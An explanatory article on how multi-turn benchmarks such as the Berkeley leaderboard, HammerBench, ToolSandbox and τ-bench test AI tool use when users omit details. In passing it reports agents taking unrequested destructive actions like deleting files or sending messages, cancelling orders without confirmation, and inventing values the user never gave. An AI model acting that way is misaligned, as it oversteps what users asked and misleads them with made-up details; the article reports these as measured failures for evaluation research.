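# How multi-turn benchmarks test AI tool use when users leave things unsaid

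## Tool calls, dialogues and the ways an intention can be hidden

A large language model produces text, so on its own it cannot check today's weather, read a customer's account or issue a refund. Developers therefore connect it to software functions, known as tools, and let it request calls to them when a task needs it. The model and its tools together are an agent. Benchmarks for tool use are standard sets of tasks that measure whether an agent requests the right calls. Early benchmarks mostly gave the agent one complete request at a time. People seldom talk to assistants that way. They leave out details, refer back to earlier remarks and change their minds, so a newer group of benchmarks tests agents over whole dialogues.

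### How a tool call works

The developer first describes each function to the model, giving its name, a sentence on what it does, and a list of its arguments, which are the values it needs to run. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses the example of a weather function called `get_weather`, which has two required arguments. The `location` argument is text, such as "Bogotá, Colombia", and `units` must be either "celsius" or "fahrenheit".

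Suppose a user now asks for the weather in Paris. The exchange has five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's message along with the function description.
2. The model replies with a tool call (also known as a function call) instead of prose. This is a structured request that names `get_weather` and sets `location` to Paris and `units` to celsius.
3. The application runs the function. The model itself never touches the weather service.
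4. The application sends the result back to the model, for instance a temperature of 25 and the unit C, together with everything that came before.
5. The model writes an answer for the user, or requests another call.

An argument of this kind is also called a slot. The word comes from older dialogue systems, which treated a conversation about a flight or a restaurant as a form with blanks to fill. Slots and arguments are so similar that *MTU-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) could turn old dialogue datasets into tool-use tests almost mechanically. In its example, "find a flight from charlotte to las vegas" becomes a call to a flight function with two slots, one for each city. The user states both values in that sentence, but the task becomes difficult when the user doesn't give them directly.

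Benchmarks in this field often measure length in turns and steps. A turn is one user message and the agent's reply to it. A step is one tool call, or one batch of parallel calls, that the agent makes within a turn. If a user asks for the weather in Beijing and Shanghai, the agent can request both lookups at once, so the turn has one step. If the user asks for the weather "where my next meeting is", the agent has to read the calendar before it can look up the weather, so the turn has two steps.

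### Testing one complete request

A single-turn test gives the agent one message that contains everything it needs. A program then compares the agent's call with a written reference answer, the call that counts as correct. Matching character by character would be too strict, since the same call can list its arguments in a different order. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe as the de facto standard, compares syntax trees. Its checker parses each call into its parts, tolerates differences in order and formatting, and requires the correct type for each value (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026).

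The first large collections date from 2023 and 2024. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes ToolBench, a collection of 16,464 real web functions with requests written by ChatGPT. ToolBench had no fixed reference answers, so ChatGPT also judged the results. *StableToolBench* (2024) later found that only 44.4% of the functions still worked. The Berkeley leaderboard was online by March 2024, when the blogger Willison linked to it (*Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*, 2024). Its early versions included only self-contained requests.

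Patil and colleagues report that the best models excel at single-turn calls, while memory, decisions that depend on earlier events and long tasks remain open problems. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) also points out a weakness in the single-turn format. Some earlier tests included requests with a missing detail or no suitable tool, but they checked only whether the agent made a call. An agent that didn't call the weather function but invented a temperature would pass.

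### "How about Shanghai?"

In an example from *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a user asks about the weather in Beijing today, gets an answer, and then types "How about Shanghai?" The agent has to infer from the previous turn that the user wants today's weather. The benchmark's human editors used this short question to replace a machine-written line that repeated the whole question.

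Recovering the rest of the sentence is only part of the work, because in a dialogue the agent also has to decide what kind of reply each message needs. Ross and colleagues distinguish four kinds, and the weather conversation can produce all of them:

- "How about Shanghai?" needs a tool call.
- "And where my sister lives?" needs a question, if nothing in the dialogue or the agent's tools reveals where that is.
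- "Which of the two is warmer?" needs an answer without a tool, since both temperatures are already on the page.
- "Book me a train to the warmer one" needs an admission that no tool fits, because the agent has only a weather function.

To test these choices, Ross and colleagues started from Berkeley requests with known correct calls. A language model rewrote some requests to leave out the value of one required argument, and for others it wrote a related request that the tool could not serve. The test has 1,295 items where the agent should make a call, 1,062 where it should ask a follow-up question and 1,295 where it should say it cannot help. A direct answer is never right, because every item needs live data, a database or something similar.

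Most of the openly available models tested tended not to say that they could not answer, and many called a tool when they should have asked a question. Llama 3.1 8B preferred a tool call 67% of the time even when the test supplied no tools. Larger size did not clearly help. Three Qwen 2.5 models all scored about 50%, although the largest has 24 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models tested are old and mostly small. The test also recorded which of four prewritten replies a model gave the highest probability, which may differ from what it would have written on its own.

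Models may still guess at details that users leave out. Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool use with Claude*, warns that a model asked only "What's the weather?" might fill in "New York, NY" as the location. Anthropic's larger Opus models are much more likely to notice that information is missing and ask for it, while the mid-sized Sonnet may infer a plausible value.

An agent that asks for missing information must also use the reply. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to cover this step. It removes the multiple-choice options, keeps 3,109 of the items, and adds a follow-up message for cases where the agent should ask or decline. That message supplies the missing argument or tool, and the agent should then make the call. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats decisions about whether to call a tool as a separate category of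 evaluation.

### Five places where the missing part can lie

In this literature, "hidden" mostly means unstated and doesn't imply that the user is concealing something or acting in bad faith. How the agent should handle an unstated detail depends on where the detail is.

| Where the missing part lies | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier dialogue | "How about Shanghai?" after a question about Beijing's weather | Infer |
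| The user's head | "Send Li a message", with no hint of what to write | Ask |
| The state of the device or database | "Text Li that I'm late", while the phone's mobile service is off | Look up |
| A later change of mind | "Actually, make it Guangzhou" | Infer that the new value replaces the old one |
| Preferences never voiced | A temperature in Celsius or in Fahrenheit | Infer or look up; ask if a wrong guess would be costly |

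Details in the earlier dialogue and in the state of a device are recoverable information, meaning the agent can find them without asking the user. Asking about them is a mild mistake. A user who has just asked about Beijing's weather does not expect to hear "What would you like to know about Shanghai?" But the agent cannot find the text of a message to Li by rereading or searching, so it needs a clarification, which is a question about a detail it cannot recover.

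When a request leaves out the state of the device, the user may not know that anything is missing. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a phone with its mobile service off. The agent discovers the problem when its call to the messaging function fails, and should then switch the service on and try again.

Unlike an omission, a change of mind leaves two values for the same slot in the dialogue, and the agent must use the newer one. Correcting a weather lookup has no side effects. But if the agent has already booked a hotel in Shanghai, "make it Guangzhou" also implies a cancellation, and the agent may reasonably ask whether the user accepts the cancellation fee. Wang and colleagues include such updated values in the harder part of their test set.

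Preferences are the least clear-cut of the five. OpenAI's own weather function requires a `units` argument, but someone who asks about the weather in Paris will almost never mention units. It makes sense for the agent to guess, because the user's language or location usually gives a good clue, an error does little harm, and most people would find a question irritating. The same reasoning favors asking before buying a non-refundable ticket, where a mistake does more harm. Reference answers are also harder to write for preferences, because two people could type the same words and want different things.

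These boundaries depend partly on how developers build the software. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If an earlier menu has established which order the customer means, the code can pass the order number itself, so the agent can't get it wrong. Benchmark designers make a similar choice when they decide which details to leave for the agent to find and what its tools can reveal.

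### Who plays the user

A dialogue test needs someone to play the user, and hiring people for every run would be slow and expensive, so benchmarks use two substitutes.

A scripted user is a list of messages written in advance. Every agent receives the same words in the same order, so scores are easy to compare, and each turn can have a reference answer prepared for it. But a script cannot respond to the agent. If an agent asks "Which Li do you mean?" and the next scripted line is "Tell her I'm running late", the question goes unanswered, even though it may have been sensible. Scripts therefore suit tests where the agent can find the missing details by itself, or where the gap is so obvious that only one question makes sense. In some scripted tests, the agent's earlier replies also come from the script. Lu and colleagues call such dialogues "off-policy", since the agent is continuing a conversation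 that it did not conduct, and its own earlier errors do not carry over into later turns. The Berkeley leaderboard's later multi-turn tests also use fixed user messages.

A simulated user is a second language model with private instructions that give the user's goal and the information the user has. It replies to the agent's messages, so a benchmark can test whether the agent asks for information that appears only in those instructions. Two runs of the same task may then go quite differently, so comparing the agent's calls with a single prescribed sequence is a poor way to score them. Benchmarks usually check the final contents of a database, or key events that must happen along the way.

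The simulated user can also make mistakes, such as stating a made-up fact or losing track of its instructions, and the resulting failure is then counted against the agent. Yu and colleagues object that simulated users behave too flawlessly, which makes tasks easier than real ones, and that using them makes scores unstable. Their own benchmark uses fixed dialogues that people have edited.

### Why whole-dialogue success falls quickly

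Dialogue benchmarks report two kinds of score, and the gap between them can be misleading. Task success is the share of individual requests that the agent handles correctly, while whole-dialogue success is the share of dialogues in which it handles every request correctly.

If an agent gets each request right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting a whole dialogue of *n* requests right is *pⁿ*. At 60% per request, it gets about 13% of four-request dialogues fully right. Another 35% contain exactly one mistake but still count as failures. An agent needs about 84% per request to get half of its four-request dialogues fully right. At 90% per request, it gets 66% of them fully right, or 43% if the dialogues are twice as long.

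Real errors are not independent. They may cluster because some dialogues are hard throughout. In the extreme case, an agent with 60% task success completes every request in six dialogues out of ten and none in the other four, so its whole-dialogue success is also 60%. If every dialogue instead has at least one failure, whole-dialogue success is zero. The formula is still a useful baseline. Yu and colleagues' best model completed 61% of single tasks and 14% of four-task dialogues, almost exactly what independence would give.

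If an agent fails only the second turn of a four-turn dialogue, Wang and colleagues' definitions give it a success rate of 0 and an average over turns of 0.75. Two other measures fall between these scores. One is a softer average, based on the view that an early error can spoil what follows. A correct turn that comes *k* turns after the latest error earns 1 − *e*⁻ᵏ instead of a full point, so the third turn earns 0.63, the fourth 0.86, and the whole dialogue 0.62. The other measure is how far into the dialogue the first mistake comes, here 0.5.

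A low whole-dialogue score is therefore weak evidence that conversation confuses an agent. The score would also drop from 60% to 13% if a benchmark grouped four unrelated single-turn tests and required the agent to pass all of them. A lower success rate on individual requests when they are part of a dialogue would be stronger evidence. The cleanest way to check for this is a paired test, which runs the same task twice and changes only how the user behaves.

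## Fixed dialogues with missing or changed details: the Berkeley leaderboard and HammerBench

The Berkeley leaderboard comes close to offering paired tests, because its multi-turn part contains several versions of each conversation. This part, introduced in version 3 in 2024 and kept in version 4, has 800 tasks. In each task, a scripted user makes a series of requests, and the agent carries them out on simulated services: a file system, a stock-trading account, a travel agency, a car, a messaging app, a social network, a support desk and a calculator. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) counts 128 functions across the eight services.

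The tasks come from 200 scenarios, each in four versions:

- The base version gives the agent every function and value it needs.
- The long-context version makes the same requests but gives the agent much more text to work through.
- The missing-parameter version leaves one value out of one request. ("Parameter" is another word for a slot.)
- The missing-function version takes one function away for one turn.

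The last two versions have an extra turn that supplies the missing piece. Base conversations average just under four turns, and the incomplete ones just under five.

### One scenario with two different gaps

*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes a scenario in which a driver refuels and starts a car. The table shows the scenario's two incomplete versions, with the reference answer for each turn in brackets.

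| Turn | Missing-parameter version | Missing-function version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convert "some gallons" to liters (no call) | Convert 60 gallons to liters (convert) |
| 2 | The amount is 60 gallons (convert) | Add 20 gallons of fuel (refuel) |
| 3 | Add 20 gallons of fuel (refuel) | Start the car, while the agent has no function for locking doors (no call) |
| 4 | Start the car (set parking brake, lock doors, press brake pedal, start engine) | A fixed message announces the door-locking function (the same four calls) |
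| 5 | Check the tires, and find a repair shop if the pressure is below 33 | The same request |

In the missing-parameter version, the agent cannot find out the number of gallons on its own, so it should ask. The user gives the number in the next message whether or not the agent asked.

In the missing-function version, the user leaves nothing out. The engine will not start while a door is unlocked, so the agent cannot finish the job and should tell the user. According to *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the user's next message is empty, and the test software replaces it with a standard announcement that the function is now available. The agent must then complete the earlier request without the user repeating it.

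An agent could sensibly set the parking brake on turn 3, since the user asked for that and it doesn't depend on the locks. But the leaderboard's definition of the category requires a reply with no tool call. Liu and Han found 27 turns like this among the 231 they checked by hand.

### Two checks after every turn

The test software runs the agent's calls on one copy of each service and the reference calls on another. After each turn, it compares them in two ways.

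The state check requires the visible contents of both copies to match. If the agent doesn't press the brake pedal on turn 4, the engine stays off in its copy but runs in the reference copy, so the turn fails.

The agent passes the response check if the results it has received so far include every result that the reference calls returned on that turn. This check covers requests that change nothing, such as converting gallons to liters. The conversion has no effect on the car, so the state check alone could not show whether the agent had done it.

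A turn also fails if the reference answer contains a call and the agent makes none. The agent may make several calls in a row within a turn. *Switchcraft* (2026) gives the limit as 21.

The leaderboard scores whole dialogues, and a conversation passes only if every turn passes. A model gets no credit for repairing a mistake on a later turn. Mistakes can also spread, because the services keep their contents between turns, so a wrong booking on turn 2 is still there on turn 3. In the missing-parameter version of the car scenario, GPT-5.4 correctly asked for the number of gallons but failed the whole task because it mishandled the brake pedal three turns later.

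The checks can be strict about formatting but lax about repeated calls. A model that reported "32.0 PSI" failed because the reference answer was "32 PSI". An agent can read the same inbox four times without penalty, because extra calls matter only if they leave the services in a different state.

### Scores in 2026

The table gives the percentage of conversations each model passed in two 2026 studies. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, and Kovalenko and Redchych tested the other four models. Llama-xLAM-2-8B is a small open model specially trained to call tools.

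| Model | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.0 | 52.0 | 41.0 | 44.5 | 49.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 41.4 |

All five models score 12.5 to 20 points lower when a parameter is missing than on the base version. These scores are for whole dialogues, so Sonnet's 71.5% on base conversations would correspond to about 91% per turn if errors were independent.

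The table does not show how the strongest current models perform, because Kovalenko and Redchych's $100 budget for commercial models was too small to include Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Qwen3-8B averaged 41.4% in their study and 39.4% in Zhao and colleagues' study, but only 17.1% in Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*.

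The ranking of the top models depends on how the test treats extra calls. Kovalenko and Redchych rescored the same conversations and failed any in which the agent repeated certain changes or took an unrequested destructive action, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Llama-xLAM's average fell from 70.1% to 53.6%, while Sonnet's fell from 64.9% to 59.1%, which put Sonnet ahead.

### The incomplete turn does not count

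The leaderboard does not directly score whether an agent notices a gap and says so, though its two incomplete categories appear to test this. The reference answer for the incomplete turn contains no calls, and studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Liu and Han found that the checker skips the turn. Kovalenko and Redchych, however, describe these turns as rewarding an agent for asking a question.

The leaderboard's developers began checking these turns on October 31, 2024 but stopped eight days later, explaining that they would instead test whether the agent performed correctly once it had the missing information. A guess therefore changes the result only if it affects later turns.

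As a result, a model can fail after guessing a missing detail correctly, or pass after guessing it wrong. In one task, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company, and the next message names Apple. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple and placed the order immediately. It failed because it made no call on the next turn, when the reference answer placed the order. GPT-5.4, which Liu and Han had instructed to act without asking questions, tried to buy a stock called "PROM". The simulated exchange rejected the order, so nothing changed, and GPT-5.4 went on to pass.

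Agents that rarely ask questions can score well. Zhao and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter xLAM model asked a question in only 19.5% of missing-parameter conversations, compared with 84% for Qwen3-8B. But in the table above, xLAM scores 29 points higher than Qwen3-8B in that category.

Liu and Han used the leaderboard's own conversations to measure something it leaves out, which is how well agents decide whether to act or hold back. They paired 223 incomplete requests with complete versions of the same requests. An agent should act on the complete version, for example by placing an order, and hold back on the incomplete one. An agent that always acts scores 50%, as does one that never acts. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the seven models, at 80.7%, but the official scoring ranked it sixth on the same incomplete tasks. Qwen3.6-27B ranked first in the official scoring and fifth on this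 measure. The leading models were too close together for their exact order to mean much, but the official scores clearly did not track how well models made this decision.

When Liu and Han gave GPT-5.4 a short instruction to act without asking or refusing, its official missing-parameter score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. The share of incomplete turns on which it tried to change something also doubled, from 11.4% to 22.8%. Across the three categories they tested, 83 conversations changed from fail to pass. In about 55% of these, GPT-5.4 had previously stopped making calls on a later turn and now kept going, so more guessing does not seem to explain the improvement.

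A training experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that the missing-function score depends mostly on what the model does after the function becomes available. They trained a Gemma model on one reply at a time. Training it on the reply right after the function became available raised the score from 14% to 28%, while training it on the reply before that lowered the score to 9.5%.

### HammerBench: a call at every turn

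People using a phone assistant are often less orderly than the Berkeley scripts, which leave out one item and supply it on the next turn. For *HammerBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked at anonymized phone-assistant logs and found that 76% of requests had fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words). They built a test around 1,063 functions modeled on popular phone apps. Its core is 1,098 scripted dialogues that start with an imperfect instruction, such as "Share the violation information." The user then fills in the details as the assistant asks for them.

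HammerBench splits each dialogue into snapshots, one per turn. At every snapshot, the agent must fill in as much of the function call as it can and leave unknown slots blank. If the user has said only "Share the traffic violation information in Portland", the correct call sets the city to Portland and leaves the license plate, time, recipient and sharing method empty. An ordinary program can then detect which details are missing and generate a question.

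The agent's instructions forbid it to ask questions, and other software decides whether to ask. HammerBench therefore tests whether the agent keeps track of what the user has said. The developers have some evidence that this arrangement works. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to write snapshots and another to ask its own questions. The snapshot version completed 84 of 100 conversations, compared with 68 for the other.

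The dialogues vary in several ways:

- The assistant asks two questions and the user answers only one.
- The user abandons a half-finished request for an unrelated one, and the agent should end the old session.
- The user corrects a value before the call: "The number I booked is G123. I'm sorry, Booked trips is D789."
- The user changes a value after the call, for example by giving a new destination for a route. The agent should keep the old starting point.
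- The user points to outside information, such as a license plate "mentioned in the notebook". The script includes the text of the note, so the agent only has to find the right detail in it.

Three of HammerBench's measures show where an agent goes wrong. The progress rate is *k/n*, where *k* is the number of correct turns before the first error and *n* is the total number of turns. An agent that fails only the second of four turns scores 1/4. The parameter hallucination rate measures how often the agent adds parameters that do not belong in the call, typically by inventing a value the user never gave. The parameter missing rate measures how often the agent leaves out parameters that belong in it. HammerBench counts wrong values for correct parameters separately.

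Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None is current, so the results describe the models of 2024 and early 2025. Invented parameters were most common at the start of a dialogue, when the agent had the least information. Their rate fell from 37% on the first snapshot to 15% on the last for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 8.5% to 6.6% for GPT-4o. Missing parameters became more common as the dialogue went on for nine of the ten models, partly because later calls contain more details to leave out.

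Models could also invent a value when the user answered only part of a question. In one example, the assistant asks for a passenger's name and ID number, and the user gives only the name, Bob. The model fills in the ID as "123456789". ToolACE-8B's progress rate fell from 46% when users answered every question to 26% when they answered only one of several, while GPT-4o's fell from 73% to 69%.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of changed values by comparing dialogues that contained a change with versions of the same requests that did not. Corrections before the call did not lower the progress rate of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they lowered that of the eight open models by 1 to 5 points. Changes after the call lowered the progress rate of all ten models by 6 to 12 points. They suggest that models treat a request as finished once the call has run and then ignore what came before.

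Some of that second drop probably comes from the measure. A change after the call adds a turn, and the progress rate tends to fall as dialogues get longer, even if no turn is harder than the others. An agent that gets each turn right 77% of the time would have an average progress rate of 68% over two turns and 61% over three. GPT-4o fell from 68% to 56%, so the extra turn could account for more than half of the drop.

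References to outside information give a cleaner comparison, because they replace a detail in an existing message. All ten models lost 4 to 14 points. In one error, a user said the time of a taxi ride was in a Facebook message, and the model chose Facebook as the way to share the ride.

Results on abandoned requests may partly reflect how readily a model declines to call a function. Hammer2.1-7B, a small model that shares several developers with the benchmark, handled 95% of these requests correctly, compared with 76% for GPT-4o and 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was also the best of the ten models at rejecting single requests that no available function could fulfill.

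### Details scattered across a group chat

In DICE-Bench, the agent reads a conversation between two to four people and works out which function they need. To book a hotel, for example, it might have to take the city from one message and the date from another. The conversations have up to four rounds, each ending in a call, and later rounds can depend on earlier ones. *DICE-BENCH* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write the conversations and kept 1,607 after automatic and human checks.

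The agent must give exactly the right function and values. GPT-4o succeeded on 74% of one-round chats and 59% of four-round chats. People who tried a sample of 311 chats scored 81% and 49%. Since people normally follow group conversations fairly well, their scores suggest that some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous chats or overly strict reference answers.

### What scripted users can and cannot test

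Scripts are cheap to run because they don't need a second model to play the user or an LLM judge. Kovalenko and Redchych ran Claude Haiku 5.5 through all 800 Berkeley tasks for $2.75 and Sonnet 5.5 for about $51. Other researchers can also rescore saved conversations with new rules, as Liu and Han did.

Even with a fixed script, results vary between runs. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran the same open models twice under conditions that made no measurable difference, between 22 and 147 of the 800 verdicts changed. Fixed reference answers can also be wrong. Liu and Han confirmed defects in 31 Berkeley tasks, including one whose reference answer listed a priority of 4 instead of 5.

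A larger problem is that the script contains no replies to an agent's questions. In the base conversations, 322 of the 734 turns require a destructive action such as deleting a file, sending a message or placing an order, and the reference answers never include a request for confirmation. An agent that stops to check gets no reply and fails the turn.

To estimate how much this silence lowers scores, Kovalenko and Redchych added a simple rule-based user that could approve or reject a proposed action and repeat the original request. Haiku's average rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. Haiku passed 29 of the 101 conversations in which the new user spoke, compared with 11 of the same conversations under the original script. The xLAM models almost never asked anything, and their scores barely changed. Qwen3-8B asked often but did not improve, because it did not reliably act on the answers. The original script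 therefore puts some agents at a disadvantage, but a more responsive user would not fix most of their failures.

Scripts also continue as if the agent had succeeded. In the share-buying task, the user asks for the order's details and then asks to cancel it, even if the agent never placed the order. A real customer would probably notice and ask what had gone wrong.

HammerBench avoids this problem because the assistant's earlier replies also come from the script, so each snapshot starts from a correct history. But this means it can't test whether an agent can recover from its own mistakes.

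## Simulated users with a private goal: ToolSandbox and τ-bench

A simulated user can answer a question, turn down an offer or point out that nothing has happened. Two benchmarks from 2024 use simulated users to test different kinds of hidden intent. ToolSandbox, from Apple, gives the agent a phone whose settings may block what the user wants. τ-bench, from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, gives the agent a company's rules and a customer who may want something the rules forbid.

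### ToolSandbox: requests that depend on the phone

ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools for common phone functions, including contacts, messages, reminders and maps. Four settings affect what the tools can do. Sending a message needs mobile service, looking up a stock price needs Wi-Fi, and finding the user's position needs location services. Low-battery mode stops the agent from turning on any of the other three. An agent may therefore have to resolve two errors to send a message: the message fails because mobile service is off, and mobile service won't turn on because the phone is in low-battery mode.

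In the 192 scenarios of this kind, the user says only what they want and leaves the agent to discover the obstacle.

ToolSandbox makes another 224 scenarios impossible by withholding a necessary tool. For example, the user might want a reminder for 5 PM tomorrow when the agent has no way to find out today's date. The agent should say it can't complete the task. The missing tool is easy to overlook because the agent has every other tool it needs.

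The benchmark also has 224 scenarios that open with a vague or incomplete request, such as "Create a reminder", and the agent has to ask for the missing details. The three groups overlap, so one scenario can combine an incomplete request with a setting that blocks the requested action.

### Scoring with milestones and minefields

ToolSandbox scores a conversation by its milestones, which are events that must occur. The scenario in which a user wants to send a text message while mobile service is off has four:

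1. The phone's settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts for the right person, either before or after the service comes on.
3. After both of these, the agent calls the messaging function with the right number and text.
4. The message database then contains a message to exactly that number, with text close to what the user wanted.

The scoring software saves a snapshot at every turn and rates how well each milestone matches each snapshot, from 0 to 1. It then assigns milestones to turns to get the highest average rating, while keeping the milestones in a permitted order. An agent that tries to send the message, gets an error, switches on the service and tries again reaches all four milestones and scores 1, as does an agent that checks the settings first.

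An agent that switches on the service, finds the contact and then gives up scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, even though it never sent the user's message. GPT-4o's average of 73 in 2024 therefore doesn't mean that it completed 73% of the scenarios.

Some errors lower the score more than others. For the fourth milestone, the software takes the geometric mean of the match scores for the phone number and the text. If the number is right and the text has a similarity of 0.81, the milestone score is √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9. If the number is wrong, the score is √(0 × 0.81) = 0, and it would be 0 regardless of the text.

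Minefields are events that must not occur. If the agent triggers one, its score for the whole scenario is zero. ToolSandbox uses them mainly when it has withheld a tool. In one example, GPT-4 needed to work out the time between now and another date but had no tool that reported the current time. It would have had to invent the current time to call the time-difference function, so calling that function was a minefield. GPT-4 made up a time, called the function and scored zero.

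This rule also rewards agents that do very little. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 76.8 on scenarios with a withheld tool, compared with 42.0 for GPT-4o. But Mistral-7B scored 9.5 on tasks that needed several calls. It often failed to recognize that it should call a tool, so it avoided the minefields. Lu and colleagues call its high score a side effect.

Another result depends on how strictly the test treats timing. In scenarios where a setting blocks the task, GPT-4 scored 69.2, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.6. GPT-4 tended to request calls in parallel, such as switching on Wi-Fi and looking up a holiday in the same step. The test software always makes the lookup fail in such cases, as if it had run first, though on a real phone it might sometimes succeed. The penalty is reasonable because an agent shouldn't rely on luck, but it doesn't measure how well the agent understands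 the user.

Open-weight models released since then still fall short of a perfect score on ToolSandbox. In 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested nine such models, whose average scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. Instructing three of them to keep trying the available tools before giving up raised their scores by 3 to 7 points, so some of the failures came from stopping too early.

### Keeping the simulated user honest

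A simulated user that knows only its goal may invent details when the agent asks for them. In one ToolSandbox scenario, the user wants to move the next reminder to 5 PM tomorrow. When the agent asked for more information, the simulated user said the reminder was about a doctor's appointment, which did not exist. An agent that relied on that answer could have searched for the wrong thing.

Lu and colleagues dealt with this by adding a "knowledge boundary" to the simulated user's instructions. It includes the text of the reminder, about buying a navy bathing dress, along with an instruction not to reveal it and a statement that the user knows nothing more. The user can then recognize a correct answer without giving it away. The researchers also added short example dialogues that only the simulated user could see.

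ToolSandbox checked all 1,032 conversations by hand under each setup. The simulated user invented facts in 12.4% of conversations with the goal alone, 7.8% with the boundary and 7.0% with both additions. Failures to follow instructions, such as starting to act like the assistant, fell from 6.2% to 0.8%.

The simulated user's remaining error rate was about 8% whether the agent was GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its mistakes therefore probably did not favor any of these agents, but they could still have lowered every agent's score.

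### τ-bench: a customer's wishes and a company's rules

ToolSandbox doesn't test whether an agent confirms important actions or checks the user's identity, though both are routine in customer service. τ-bench has 115 tasks at an online store and 50 at an airline, and in each the agent must follow a written policy while helping a simulated customer.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark's second version, prints the private instructions for a store customer named Ivan Hernandez. He wants to know when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If that is impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If he can't do that either, he wants to keep the order.

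The agent knows none of this when the conversation starts. The guidelines for simulated users say to reveal information gradually and to wait until the agent asks for a specific detail. Here is how the instructions and the store's policy fit together:

| Point in the conversation | What the customer knows or wants | What the policy says | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Knows his name and zip code, but not his email address | Identify every customer by email, or by name and zip code | Ask for his name and zip code |
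| Opening question | When will the order arrive? | The agent may share order details after identification | Look up the order |
| First request, if the order hasn't shipped | Cancel only the air purifier | The agent can cancel a whole order but can't remove an item | Refuse |
| Second request | Cancel everything and refund it to a gift card | Refunds for canceled orders go to the original payment method | Explain where the refund would go |
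| Last resort | Keep the order if a gift-card refund is impossible | The agent needs an explicit "yes" before any change | Leave the order alone |

If Ivan paid by credit card, the best outcome is that nothing changes. An overeager agent could wrongly cancel the whole order as soon as he asks, before telling him the refund will go to his card. An agent that strictly enforces the policy but never asks for his zip code would not reach the order.

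The policy may also leave a way around the problem. Customers can switch the payment for a pending order to a gift card that has enough money on it, so an agent could suggest doing this before canceling. The policy does not specify whether the gift card would then count as the "original payment method" and receive the refund. Gaps like this make it difficult to write a single reference answer.

### Comparing final databases

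When the conversation ends, τ-bench compares the store's or airline's database with the one that the reference answer would produce. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a particular fact. The number and sequence of lookups don't affect the score, and the agent gets no partial credit for finding the right customer's order if it then changes that order incorrectly.

This matches what a business cares about most, which is whether the right order was canceled and the right amount refunded.

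But the final database doesn't show how the agent reached it. The store's policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get explicit agreement. An agent that cancels the right order without asking leaves the same database as one that asks first. And when the right outcome is to change nothing, as it may be for Ivan, an agent that does nothing leaves the correct database and fails only if the task checks for information in its replies.

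### Measuring reliability with pass^k

A customer-service agent that succeeds three times out of four may look good in a demonstration but still fail too often for real use. τ-bench therefore runs each task several times and reports pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed.

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, its pass^k on that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs:

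pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The benchmark then averages this over all tasks. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks four times each:

| Task | Successful runs | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. A second agent that succeeds in three of four runs on every task has the same pass^1 of 0.75, but its pass^4 is zero because it never succeeds in all four runs of a task. Pass^k is easily confused with pass@k, a common measure in programming tests. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so it rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls.

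An agent that fails consistently is of little use, and it scores low on pass^k. Princeton University's reliability page for the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 13 agents and scores the consistency of their outcomes separately from their accuracy. The least accurate agent, which succeeded 21.3% of the time, had the highest consistency score, 0.72. It probably failed many of the same tasks every time.

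### τ²-bench: when only the user can act

In both ToolSandbox and the original τ-bench, the agent makes all the changes and the user only talks. In technical support, the customer often has to make the changes. τ²-bench, released in June 2025, adds a telecom domain in which the simulated user has tools too.

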